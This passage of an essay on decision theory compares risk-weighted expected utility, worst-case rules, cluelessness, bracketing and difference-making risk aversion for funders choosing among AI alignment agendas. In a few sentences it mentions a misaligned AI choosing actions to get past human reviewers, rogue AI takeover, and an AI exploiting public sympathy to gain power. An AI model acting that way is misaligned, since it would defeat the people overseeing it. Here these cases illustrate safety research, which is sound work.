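So a risk-averse funder has good reason to move money from A towards B, but not to promote extinction. The same reasoning applies within agenda A. If astronomical suffering results in 5% of the cases where a project averts extinction, rather than 1.1%, A's gain at k = 2 falls from 0.81 to 0.39. If it results in none of them, the gain rises to 0.93. A risk-averse funder choosing between two ways to prevent an AI takeover should consider what kind of world each would leave, and may reasonably accept a smaller reduction in extinction risk in return for a lower risk of astronomical suffering.

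Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also found a strange result that should make funders a little wary of REU. Suppose civilisation on any planet has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, worth −100, with the same result on every planet. With r(p) = p², that gamble is worth −2, so someone following the rule would prefer an empty planet, worth 0. Humanity can either die out now, leaving a neighbouring planet to face the gamble, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of working and would let it prevent civilisation there too before dying out.

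REU values dying out now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though waiting offers a chance to replace a gamble worth −2 with a certain 0, which is better by REU's own standards. Waiting halves the chance of utopia on the neighbouring planet from 70% to 35%, which cuts its weight from 0.49 to about 0.12. It also halves the chance of dystopia, but the weight of dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. A funder who values keeping options open, as many people who work on the long-term future do, can't assume that REU favours doing so.

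### Counting the same badness twice

Risk aversion and strong disapproval of suffering can have almost the same effect on an agenda's estimated gain. Changing the value of astronomical suffering from −500 to −1,000 raises B's gain to 1.04, and keeping −500 but setting k = 2 raises it to 1.06. A funder who makes both changes for the same reason gets a gain of 2.05, nearly four times the original 0.54.

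The two changes look so similar because the risk function multiplies the weight of an unlikely worst outcome by about k. But doubling the badness of suffering slightly lowers A's gain, while setting k = 2 raises it, because extinction also gets extra weight as a bad outcome. A funder who wants to protect against both extinction and suffering is probably thinking of the risk function. One who thinks the table understates how bad torture is should change the value it gives torture.

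A funder can also mistake caution about money for caution about everything. A donor who thinks $25 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of $100 might have k = 2, or might use plain expected value but value each extra dollar less than the last. A funder who infers k = 2 from that choice and applies it to human lives may be relying on an attitude that is only about money, so Sheila's birds are a better test than the donor's choice.

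Extra weight can also enter through the probabilities. A cautious researcher who believes astronomical suffering has a 1% chance may report 2% to be safe, and the funder may then apply k = 2 to a figure that already includes a margin for caution. To avoid this, the funder can ask for the researcher's best estimate, set the value of each outcome as if it were certain to happen, and choose k by considering gambles unrelated to AI.

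## Planning for the worst case

Under REU, an unlikely disaster gets more weight than its probability, but the weight still shrinks as the disaster becomes less likely. Worst-case rules instead rank options only by their worst outcome or worst credible estimate. The name covers at least three rules, and each gives a different answer in the running example.

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of probabilities. Astronomical suffering, valued at −500, remains possible under all three agendas and if no grant is made, so all four options tie. One refinement breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Extinction is worth 0 under every agenda, but C raises the value of a mediocre future from 40 to 41, so C wins. C would still win if it raised that value by only a millionth, so its win has little to do with guarding against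 disaster.

Another rule minimises the probability of the worst outcome. It ranks B first, because B lowers the chance of astronomical suffering from 1% to 0.9%, while C leaves it at 1% and A raises it to 1.011%. People probably have this ranking in mind when they say that worst-case thinking favours work on s-risks. But the rule gives no weight to other outcomes. If A removed nearly all the danger of extinction and B cut the chance of astronomical suffering by one part in a billion, B would still come first.

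The rule would even rank certain extinction above all three agendas, because extinction would cut the chance of astronomical suffering to zero. Maximin would do the same, since a guaranteed 0 is better than a possible −500. Most people will think a rule with this implication is mistaken, even though nobody could guarantee extinction and a failed attempt might leave survivors in a worse world.

The remaining rule, maximin over probability estimates, deals with ambiguity. A funder who can't settle on one set of probabilities calculates an option's expected value under every credible set and judges the option by the lowest result. Suppose A might lower extinction risk by 0 to 2 percentage points, and B might lower s-risk by 0 to 0.2 points. C's effects are easier to measure, so the funder is confident that it would add between 0.9 and 1.1 units to the mediocre future.

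| Agenda | Lowest gain | Middle gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

C ranks first, although it has the lowest expected value on the middle estimates. To beat it, A would need to lower extinction risk by at least 0.73 points on every credible estimate, and B would need to lower s-risk by at least 0.08 points.

Whether C comes first depends on what the funder is unsure about. Suppose the funder knows what the agendas achieve but knows only that the s-risk is between 0.5% and 3%, with the probability of the mediocre future changing to offset it. B always removes a tenth of the s-risk. The expected value of the future is lowest if the risk is 3%, so a funder planning for the worst case uses that figure. B then comes first, gaining 1.62 units against 0.49 for A and 0.47 for C. Doubt about the size of a danger can therefore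 favour work on that danger, while doubt about whether the work succeeds favours something more reliable. Funders of s-risk research usually have both doubts. If A and B might also achieve nothing, C comes first again.

### Ambiguity aversion

Many people prefer a known probability to an unknown one, even when their best guess of the unknown one is the same. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an example with two coins. One has been tossed many times and landed heads exactly half the time. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Heads seems 50% likely on the next toss of either coin, but many people would pay more for a $10 bet on the first coin. Experimenters have found the same preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

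*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses two urns to show how a range of probabilities can explain the preference, which no single probability can. A ball from the first urn is red with a known probability of 50%, so a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $50. For the second urn, suppose the credible probabilities of red run from 40% to 60%. At the least favourable probability for each bet, a $100 bet on red is worth $40, and so is a $100 bet against red. With a single probability, the values of the two bets would add up to $100.

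Tossing a fair coin to decide which way to bet removes the ambiguity of the second urn, because it gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. It seems odd to value each bet at $40 and a random choice between them at $50. Funders can't usually hedge this way, because the facts that would make one alignment agenda fail don't reliably make another succeed.

Judging options only by their lowest estimate is also very pessimistic. Alpha-maximin softens this by giving a weight of α to the highest estimate and 1 − α to the lowest. A's score is about 1.21α, and C's is about 0.44 + 0.10α. A overtakes C when α reaches about 0.40. B overtakes C at about 0.45 but never catches A. At α = 0.5 the order is the same as under expected value, because each range is symmetrical around its middle estimate. In this example, only a strong dislike of ambiguity moves the money to C.

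Alpha-maximin ignores every estimate between the two extremes. If one enthusiast persuades the funder that A might lower extinction risk by 10 points, A's highest gain rises to 6.07 and A beats C at any α above 0.07. The funder can prevent this only by deciding that 10 points isn't credible, and the rule doesn't help with that decision.

Ambiguity aversion is different from giving bad outcomes extra weight. If one project prevents suffering and another makes a good future better, and both have the same range of possible gains, they tie under alpha-maximin, but the first is worth more under a risk-averse version of REU. A funder with both attitudes can calculate an agenda's REU gain on each estimate, then take a weighted average of the highest and lowest. With k = 2, C ranks first if α is below about 0.29, and B ranks first above that.

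### Conditions for precaution

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of a man who has a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an offer of a far better one in Chicago. To take it he has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he should stay in New York, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning he should never cross a street, because no benefit can outweigh even a negligible chance of disaster.

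The philosopher John Rawls, maximin's best-known defender, didn't recommend it for everyday choices. He and Harsanyi both asked which society people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. As Stefánsson explains, Harsanyi assumed that the choosers knew their chances of ending up in each position, and concluded that society should maximise average welfare. Rawls assumed that they had no such probabilities, and concluded that the worst off should have absolute priority. Stefánsson instead assumes that they have some idea of the probabilities but dislike ambiguity, and arrives at a form of egalitarianism. He allows that one could conclude that the veil is too sensitive to such details to settle the dispute.

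Rawls thought maximin reasonable when choosers have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these three conditions and added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who criticises broader versions of precaution, has defended a similar principle for catastrophes whose probability regulators can't estimate. He insists that regulators also consider the downsides of a precaution, including any new dangers it creates.

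Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic is a good answer to Harsanyi, since a crash on any particular flight is not realistic. But calling an outcome unrealistic amounts to saying that it is very improbable. So a funder still needs rough probabilities to decide which disasters count, even though the main reason for using maximin was that nobody had any.

The choice among alignment agendas meets some of these conditions better than others. People could hardly accept extinction or astronomical suffering. Good probabilities are also scarce, especially for astronomical suffering. Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment a high enough probability to count as realistic. Whether astronomical suffering is realistic is more contested, and a funder who decides that it isn't would treat extinction as the worst case.

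The main obstacle is the condition about a secure minimum. None of the three agendas meets it, because each leaves at least a 9% chance of extinction and about a 1% chance of astronomical suffering. The condition fits somewhat better when a government is deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system. If the government forbids the system, life might go on much as before, and citizens may care less about the benefits they would miss than about what they might lose by allowing it. Even then, another country might build the system, and sick people might wait longer for treatments it could have found. The precautionary argument is therefore stronger as a case for building AI cautiously than as a way to choose between A, B and C.

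### Arguments for putting s-risks first

Most people who put s-risks first don't rely on maximin. DiGiovanni traces the usual argument, which Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor made earlier, to three premises. The first is that people should focus on the long-term future and can predictably influence it. The second is that reducing intense suffering in that future should be among their top priorities. The third is that preventing the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce suffering.

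The premise about the worst outcomes is a claim about expected value, not a worst-case rule. Suppose a typical future contains 10 units of suffering, and one future in a hundred contains 10,000. The rare futures then account for about 91% of expected suffering. Reducing their probability by a tenth would prevent slightly more suffering on average than eliminating all suffering in the typical futures. If the worst futures were only ten times as bad as typical ones, they would account for about 9%, and the typical futures would be the better target.

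The premise about priorities is partly a value judgement. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann calls the choice between alignment and s-risk work "mainly a normative question". Someone can put s-risks first without accepting that all suffering outweighs all happiness. On one view DiGiovanni describes, creating a miserable life is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral. On another, each additional happy life adds less value than the last, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the first. With enough people in the future, B could come first under either view, even if the funder uses plain expected value.

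For funders who reject these views, the clearest practical reason to fund work on s-risks is that they are neglected. Few people work on AI safety and most of them work on alignment, so the easiest ways to reduce s-risks may still be available. Baumann adds that a funder should count the effort a problem will attract later as well as what it gets now, and he expects s-risks to stay far more neglected than alignment. However, DiGiovanni points out that people can reduce s-risks while pursuing other goals. For example, work against political polarisation might reduce them, even though its supporters mostly just want governments to function better. To the extent that such work helps, s-risks are less neglected than they look.

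Another practical reason is that the worst outcomes may be easier to prevent than the best are to achieve. DiGiovanni suggests this is because a utopia requires many conditions to hold at once, while a massive increase in suffering is simpler. This argument seems weaker, because a simple outcome can have many causes, and preventing one leaves the others. If five mutually exclusive causes were equally likely to produce astronomical suffering, a project that eliminated one would lower the risk by only a fifth.

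Another argument for preventing severe suffering appeals to moral uncertainty. Moral views disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all condemn severe suffering, so preventing it looks worthwhile to someone who doubts their own ethics. Defenders of work on preventing extinction reply that humanity must survive to reflect on ethics and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni answers that people also tend to have lost control in futures with astronomical suffering, so preventing those futures preserves the chance to reflect as well.

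The most direct objection is that the worst s-risks are too unlikely. DiGiovanni concedes that they seem much less likely than extinction, and that this limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good. Suppose the chance of astronomical suffering in the running example is 0.1% rather than 1%, and B still removes a tenth of it. B's expected gain falls to 0.05, while A's rises to 0.66. Under REU with k = 2, B's gain is still only 0.11, against 0.93 for A. B would come first by expected value only if the funder valued astronomical suffering at about −6,000, sixty times as bad as flourishing is good.

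If the outcome has a 1% probability, giving suffering slightly more weight or being mildly risk-averse is enough to rank B above A. At 0.1%, ranking B first requires a strongly suffering-focused view, a belief that B is much more effective than A, or a rule that largely ignores how unlikely the outcome is. A funder who knows which of these reasons applies will know what evidence should change the decision. For example, new evidence that B works badly should matter much more to a funder who chose B for its effectiveness than to one who followed a rule that largely ignores probability.

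Critics also doubt that anyone can influence such distant outcomes. DiGiovanni's guide recommends focusing on persistent states for this reason, but DiGiovanni has since become a leading proponent of a much more sceptical view.

### Cluelessness

A funder is clueless about two projects if their long-run effects are so uncertain that there is no reason to expect either to be better, or to expect them to be equally good. DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people who care impartially about all consequences are clueless about every choice they face. To prefer one project on the basis of such concern, a funder needs some reason to think that a person who could weigh every consequence would also prefer it. But people haven't thought of many of the possible consequences, and they understand the others only in broad categories such as "misaligned AI takes over". DiGiovanni concludes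 that impartial concern for consequences gives no reason to prefer any action. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, still give reasons to prefer some actions.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the argument to AI control, the development of safeguards that stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Control research might lower the chance that a rogue AI determines the future by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, perhaps because AI companies become complacent. It could also lower the chance of a future run by benevolent people by half a point or raise it by up to 1 point. Even a successful project might not improve the future, because some of the people who kept control could be malevolent. Control research therefore does good under some combinations of these estimates and harm under others.

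DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are arbitrary, but argues that any narrower range would be just as arbitrary. That may be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on how wide the ranges are. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that no reasonable set of estimates includes one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk. If they are right, DiGiovanni's ranges are too wide and the sign of the effect is clear.

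DiGiovanni disputes the common reply that unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad, arguing that discovering a new effect would upset the balance. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that a misaligned AI could exploit public sympathy to gain power. It is then unclear whether that person should expect more of the undiscovered effects to be bad, and how many more. People also don't discover effects at random. Someone who enjoys running projects may find reasons for them more easily than reasons against them. These are good grounds for doubting an exact balance, though a funder could accept them and still think that the known effects are enough to favour one option.

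Another objection is that everyone has to choose something. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose isn't a reason to pick either option. A traveller at an unmarked fork has to go left or right, but that isn't evidence about which road leads to town.

Several rules allow a choice without a single set of probabilities. *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (2013) describes E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It accepts an option if that option has the highest expected value on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. Maximality, a more permissive rule, excludes an option only if some other single option is better on every estimate.

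Suppose project X gains 1 unit on one estimate and nothing on another, Y does the reverse, and Z gains 0.4 on both. Under maximality all three are acceptable, because none of them beats another on both estimates. E-admissibility excludes Z because it is never best. Maximin over estimates selects Z, because its lowest gain is 0.4 and the lowest gain of X and Y is 0. Choosing the project with the best guaranteed result can therefore mean choosing one that is not best on any credible estimate.

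With the ranges in the running example, both of these permissive rules allow all three agendas. A is best if its true effect is near the top of its range, B is best if A achieves little and B a lot, and C is best if both achieve little. The rules exclude only the option of making no grant, because C is always better than that. The funder must then choose among the agendas on other grounds or pay for better estimates. If further research showed that A lowers extinction risk by at least 0.9 points, A would gain at least 0.546 units and C at most 0.539, so the rules would exclude C.

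### Bracketing

People who can't predict the distant effects of a choice often decide based on the nearer effects they understand. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to turn this habit into a theory. Their example is a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In a simple model, the malaria charity does 10 units of good for one child and the wish charity does 1 unit for another. Future generations get 50 units if natural resources last and −100 if they run out.

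The wish charity leaves the chance of running out at 30%, so its expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. Saving lives might increase the population, so with the malaria charity the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, which puts its expected value between 15 and −60. Neither charity is better on every estimate. Bracketing sets future generations aside because the estimates differ on which charity is better for them. It then compares the remaining effects, on which the malaria charity is better by 10 to 1.

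Kollin and colleagues consider two ways to do this. The "bottom-up" method compares the options for each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which is better, and adds up the results for the rest. The "top-down" method looks for the largest groups for whom one option is clearly at least as good in total, and favors that option if it is the same for all of these groups. The methods differ in a case with two possible states of the world, where nobody can say anything about how likely each state is.

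| | State 1: persons 1, 2, 3 | State 2: persons 1, 2, 3 | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option P | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Option Q | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

The bottom-up method sets aside persons 2 and 3, since either option might be better for each of them, and picks P because it is better for person 1. But Q does more good in total whichever state is real. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method, which counts all three people together and picks Q.

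*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), published under the name Impartial Partially, defends P on the grounds that person 1 can object to Q, while persons 2 and 3, each considering only their own prospects, have no clear reason to object to P. If individuals are the source of our reasons to help, their separate views should come before any total. This argument is attractive only if we ignore the outcome. Whichever state is real, choosing P denies someone 20 units of benefit, and the donor knew this in advance.

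Both methods can rank options in a circle. Suppose three projects have these effects, again with nothing known about which state is real:

| Project | Present people | Future people in state 1 | Future people in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Blue | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 23 |

Red beats Blue because the effect on future people is unclear and Red is better for present people. Blue beats Green for the same reason. But Green beats Red because its total is 1 unit higher in both states. A donor who follows these preferences could pay a small fee for each trade and end up with the original project and less money.

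Kollin and colleagues reply that a donor facing all three projects at once may choose any of them. For a series of choices, they propose a planning rule that blocks the losing trades by excluding any plan that ends in a clearly worse result than another plan the donor could carry out. They aren't sure it is the best rule, particularly when a donor could gather information that changes which effects are unclear. This is a serious gap for alignment funders, because much of research consists of gathering information.

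It's also unclear what to set aside. If a choice affects who is born, many future people exist under only one option, so their welfare can't be compared across options. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. This makes the comparison possible, but a region has no interests of its own, so it is harder to explain why the comparison should matter. The better option can also depend on which group is considered, and then bracketing can't settle the choice.

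Impartial Partially quotes another doubt from DiGiovanni, one of the theory's four authors. The effects that a donor can't weigh still matter, so a choice that ignores them may be less morally urgent than one in which they truly cancel out. Impartial Partially answers with a case of ordinary uncertainty. If an action saves a life and has equal chances of an enormous benefit and an enormous harm in the distant future, most people think the life is reason enough to act, even though one of the enormous effects will happen.

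If bracketing is right, it favours work with clear near-term effects over work on the distant future. Kollin and colleagues consider the objection that some events, such as extinction, are clearly good or bad and would settle the long-term future. They answer that we can know extinction is bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon.

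Agenda C probably does best under bracketing, because most of its benefits go to people alive now or soon. Agenda B loses nearly all of its value, since the victims of astronomical suffering would mostly be future minds. Agenda A is harder to rank. An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today, and lowering the chance of killing 8 billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A donor can count those lives without knowing anything about the distant future, provided the research clearly lowers the risk. If the research might do more harm than good by causing complacency or speeding up AI development, the donor would have to leave even those lives out of the count.

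### Worst-case thinking as a research method

Alignment researchers also plan for the worst when designing and testing methods, for reasons mostly unrelated to how a funder should divide money. The researcher Paul Christiano looks for training methods that would prevent serious misalignment however the facts about AI turn out. He proposes a method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and repairs or discards the method if he finds one. This can be faster than waiting for experiments, because one convincing story is enough to reject an idea. He can also work with simple, extreme cases, since a method meant to work everywhere has to work in those too.

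Christiano has put the chance of finding a method that survives this test at 25% to 50%, which he considers high enough to be worth the gamble. He therefore justifies the search by its odds of success, even though he requires the method itself to work in the worst case.

Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, lists several reasons for assuming the worst and argues that researchers often confuse them. One is that an opponent may be looking for the weak spot. If a misaligned AI system chooses its actions to get past ten human reviewers, it doesn't help much that they would catch 99% of harmful actions picked at random, because the system will look for an action in the other 1%. The training process is different, because it isn't trying to produce a dangerous system. If it is equally likely to produce any of a set of systems, and half of them are safe, there is a 50% chance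 of getting a safe one.

Researchers may also assume the worst to get a more general solution. Cryptographers design codes as if someone were reading every message, though usually nobody is, because a code that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Unlikely dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but thinks there may be a hundred stories that are about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of coming true, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

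A further reason is that extra work makes more difference in some conditions than in others. Shlegeris assumes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as alignment research advances. On the standard version of this curve, a little more progress helps about 25 times as much when the chance of disaster is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Expected-value reasoning therefore implies that someone who thinks disaster unlikely should prepare for worse conditions than they expect, while someone who thinks it very likely should prepare for better ones, because only then will their work change the result.

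A researcher's reason for planning for the worst case determines how they should answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched. A researcher who fears an intelligent opponent can answer that the opponent will make the unlikely thing happen, while one who wants a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and keep working on it. Shlegeris passes on Mary Phuong's suggestion to separate the question of when to *believe* that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. A funder who confuses these questions may read a proposal about an extreme scenario as a forecast and enter too high a probability in the table.

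A funder who maximises expected value may have good reason to fund research that plans for the worst case. Suppose one team has a 30% chance of finding a safeguard that works on every kind of AI system, and another has a 90% chance of finding one that works on only a fifth of the kinds that might be built. The first team offers a 30% chance of a working safeguard and the second 18%, so the funder should back the first. A funder who instead compared the teams by their lowest plausible chance of success, a rule called maximin over probability estimates, would back the second if they thought the first team's chance might be zero.

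## Wanting one's own work to make a difference

Expected value, REU and the worst-case rules all rank agendas by how the world might turn out. A funder with difference-making risk aversion, like Mustafa with his two charities, considers only how each possible course of events differs from what would have happened without the grant. If humanity would have flourished anyway, the funder gives that flourishing no weight.

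This does not change how a funder who maximises expected value ranks the agendas, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. But it can greatly change a risk-averse funder's ranking.

### The same risk function, a different ranking

Suppose agenda A changes what happens in only one case in a hundred, where it prevents an extinction that was otherwise coming. Suppose B and C also change no more than they have to. The agendas then have these chances of making a difference:

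| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes things worse | 0.011% (by 500) | 0% | 0% |
| Makes no difference | 99% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Makes things better | 0.544% (by 40) or 0.444% (by 100) | 0.1% (by 540) | 49% (by 1) |
| Expected difference | 0.607 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| Value when r(p) = p² | −0.106 | 0.0005 | 0.240 |

The bottom row applies the REU formula to the differences. C is worth 0.49² × 1 = 0.24, and B is worth 0.001² × 540, or about 0.0005. For A, the small chance of harm subtracts 0.111 and the chance of success adds only 0.005.

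A's value turns negative even though A is 89 times as likely to save humanity for a decent future as for a terrible one. Squaring reduces the weight on the 0.99% chance of success to about 0.01%. The 0.011% chance of having helped to bring about astronomical suffering gets a weight of about 0.022%, double its probability. The harm therefore has more than twice the weight of the benefit, and it is also at least five times as large as the benefit.

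When the funder applied the same function to states of the world, B was worth 1.06, A 0.81 and C 0.63. When the funder applies it to the difference the grant makes, the order is C, B, A, and making no grant is better than A. C comes first by k = 1.05, which is so little risk aversion that Sheila the birdwatcher would still take the gamble on 100 species over a guaranteed 48. A becomes worse than no grant at about k = 1.43, when she would take a guaranteed 38 over the gamble.

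Near misses make A's value negative, but A would lose to C even without them. If none of the averted extinctions ended in astronomical suffering, A would be worth 0.005, less than a fortieth of C's value. B looks harmless only because the table gives it no chance of backfiring. If B had a 0.15% chance of preventing astronomical suffering and a 0.05% chance of causing it, its expected value would still be 0.54, but its value to this funder would fall to −0.54.

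All of this assumes that a grant gets credit only for a catastrophe it prevents. A funder could instead count a lower *probability* of catastrophe as an achievement. A is then certain to achieve a one-point reduction, worth 0.607, and comes first again unless the funder doubts the size of the reduction. Nobody will ever know whether a particular grant prevented extinction, so it seems odd to make the grant's value depend on that. But a donor who wants to have actually helped someone may find little comfort in having changed a probability.

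### Rethink Priorities' models

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy modelled both ways of counting, using four models of risk aversion that a companion report describes. She applied one of them, REU, to eight states of the world. These are the combinations of whether farmed hens are suffering immensely, whether farmed shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

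Difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU) applies the same kind of weighting to the differences a donation makes, ranked from worst to best. Weighted linear utility (WLU) also weights differences, but by how bad a result is rather than by its rank. Under DMREU, a project's worst result gets the same extra weight whether it causes ten deaths or ten million, while under WLU it gets more if it causes ten million. Under both models, a donation gets credit only for the catastrophes it averts.

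The fourth model, expected difference made (EDM), gives a project credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much a project lowers it, so the model uses many estimates and gives extra weight to the worst of them. EDM is therefore a form of ambiguity aversion about one's own effect.

Duffy applied these models to twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. To avoid relying on a vast future, the calculation counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Each project combines four guesses:

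- The chance that it has any effect on the risk is either 20% or 90%.
- If it has an effect, the chance that the effect is good is either 55% or 90%.
- If it backfires, it raises the risk by at least a tenth of what success would have taken off, and at most by 60% or 100% of it, depending on the project.
- If it succeeds, the reduction per $1 billion ranges from 0.5–5 basis points in the most cautious projects to 500–1,000 in the most optimistic. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

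Duffy also scored how implausible each project was. Each favourable assumption about the first three guesses added one point, and a large reduction in risk added up to eight. Three of the twelve projects scored six or more, which Duffy labelled implausible. Scenarios 4 and 9 both passed, and they make a useful contrast:

| | Scenario 4 | Scenario 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lowering the risk | 81% | 11% |
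| Chance of no effect | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 9% | 9% |
| Reduction if it works, in basis points per $1 billion | 0.5–5 | 50–150 |
| Average reduction, in basis points per $1 billion | 1.6 | 6.9 |

The results are on a logarithmic scale. A score of 1 means 10 units of good per $1,000, and a score of 2 means 100. A score of −2 means 100 units of harm. Under expected value, a unit is roughly one year of healthy human life. Under the other models, it is a risk-weighted version of that, so it is safer to compare projects within a column than across columns.

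| Project | Expected value | DMREU, low aversion | WLU, low aversion | EDM, lower aversion | EDM, higher aversion | REU, moderate aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 9 | 2.9 | −2.7 | −2.7 | 2.3 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 7 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With low risk aversion, Scenario 9 goes from about 800 units of good per $1,000 to about 500 units of harm. The aversion is indeed low, since a donor at this DMREU setting would choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving ten for certain if the chance of success were at least 3%, compared with 1% under expected value. If the risk function has the form pᵏ, the 3% threshold implies a k of about 1.31, and Sheila would want about 40 species saved for certain.

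A rough calculation shows why the score changes so much. At the middle of its range, scenario 9 lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points for $100 million if it succeeds. With an 11% chance of success, the project has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and perhaps a 1 in 25,000 chance of causing one. At k = 1.31, the chance of preventing one gets a weight of about 6 in a million, and the chance of causing one about 53 in a million. These weights alone give a score very close to −2.7.

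Scenario 4 stays positive under both models, but DMREU cuts its value from about 190 units to about 2, far below malaria nets, while WLU cuts it to about 30, slightly above them. Two reasonable models of the same attitude therefore rank scenario 4 and malaria nets differently. Their results differ even more for scenario 7, which has the same odds as scenario 4 and a larger effect. Duffy writes that projects with such good odds can withstand a small to moderate amount of this aversion, yet scenario 7 is already slightly harmful under DMREU. Its weighted benefits and harms probably almost cancel, so small details of the model can determine whether the result is positive or negative.

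Under EDM, scenario 4 loses almost no value, because it very probably lowers the risk by some amount. Scenario 9 remains beneficial at the lower level of aversion but becomes harmful at the higher one. A low chance of backfire helps a project under every difference-making model, while a high chance of preventing a catastrophe outright matters only under DMREU and WLU, and no project of this kind can offer one.

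Under DMREU, a longer future doesn't make up for the risk of the riskier projects. The companion report includes a risky project whose effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. It scores about 5 by expected value, the highest of any project there, but about −5 under moderate DMREU, the lowest. A longer future makes both success and backfire matter more, and DMREU gives more weight to the backfire.

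This attitude also changes choices within a single cause. Rethink Priorities compares malaria nets with a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24% chance of success. The two have nearly equal expected value, but low-to-moderate aversion to having no impact cuts the campaign's relative value by at least half.

### How much to trust the figures

Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses or considered judgements. Some favour work on existential risk, such as the assumptions that all twelve projects do good on average and that a backfire is never larger than the corresponding success. Others favour nets and animal charities by treating their possible harms as small.

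One commenter on the Rethink Priorities report questioned treating nets as safe, because the people they save will eat meat. The commenter estimated that the suffering of farmed animals cancels about 9% of the benefit of the best global health charities. A 9% discount makes little difference to expected value. But it is an average, and a donor averse to doing harm would also have to consider that animals might matter much more, in which case nets might do more harm than good. The 1.3 in the table stays steady only because the effects on animals are left out.

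The REU column is also hard to interpret. Duffy writes that aversion to bad states of the world raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes. But in the table, scenario 4's lead over malaria nets shrinks from about tenfold by expected value to almost nothing under moderate REU. The remark may be true when REU is compared with the difference-making models, but a funder shouldn't cite these figures as evidence that REU favours work on extinction.

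The models compare causes such as malaria, hens and existential risk but don't separate alignment agendas from one another, so no funder could use the table to choose between A, B and C. They also leave out diminishing returns, combinations of projects, and s-risks, which the companion report mentions as a possible extension. The importance of backfire probably does carry over to alignment agendas. Every project with a 45% chance of doing harm, given that it had any effect, came out worse than doing nothing under DMREU and WLU, even at these low settings.

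Duffy reran the calculations in November 2023 with a corrected figure for the burden of malaria, and the results barely changed. In *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities announced that it would build several decision theories into its modelling, not just expected value.

### Does a benevolent person care who makes the difference?

Greaves and colleagues accept the phrase "making a difference" as a natural way to focus on what one can control. They object to combining it with risk aversion, because a donor who does so can end up choosing what is worse for the world.

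The simplest way to go wrong is to care about being the one who helps. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning in a pond where there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good herself, which nobody would call benevolence. She could avoid the mistake by comparing what happens if she jumps in with what happens if she doesn't, since things go worse if she jumps in.

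Asking that question isn't enough once the results are uncertain. Suppose a fair coin decides how well the world goes, and a donor can do nothing or fund one of two projects:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Fund the steady project | 20 | 10 |
| Fund the variable project | 10 | 30 |

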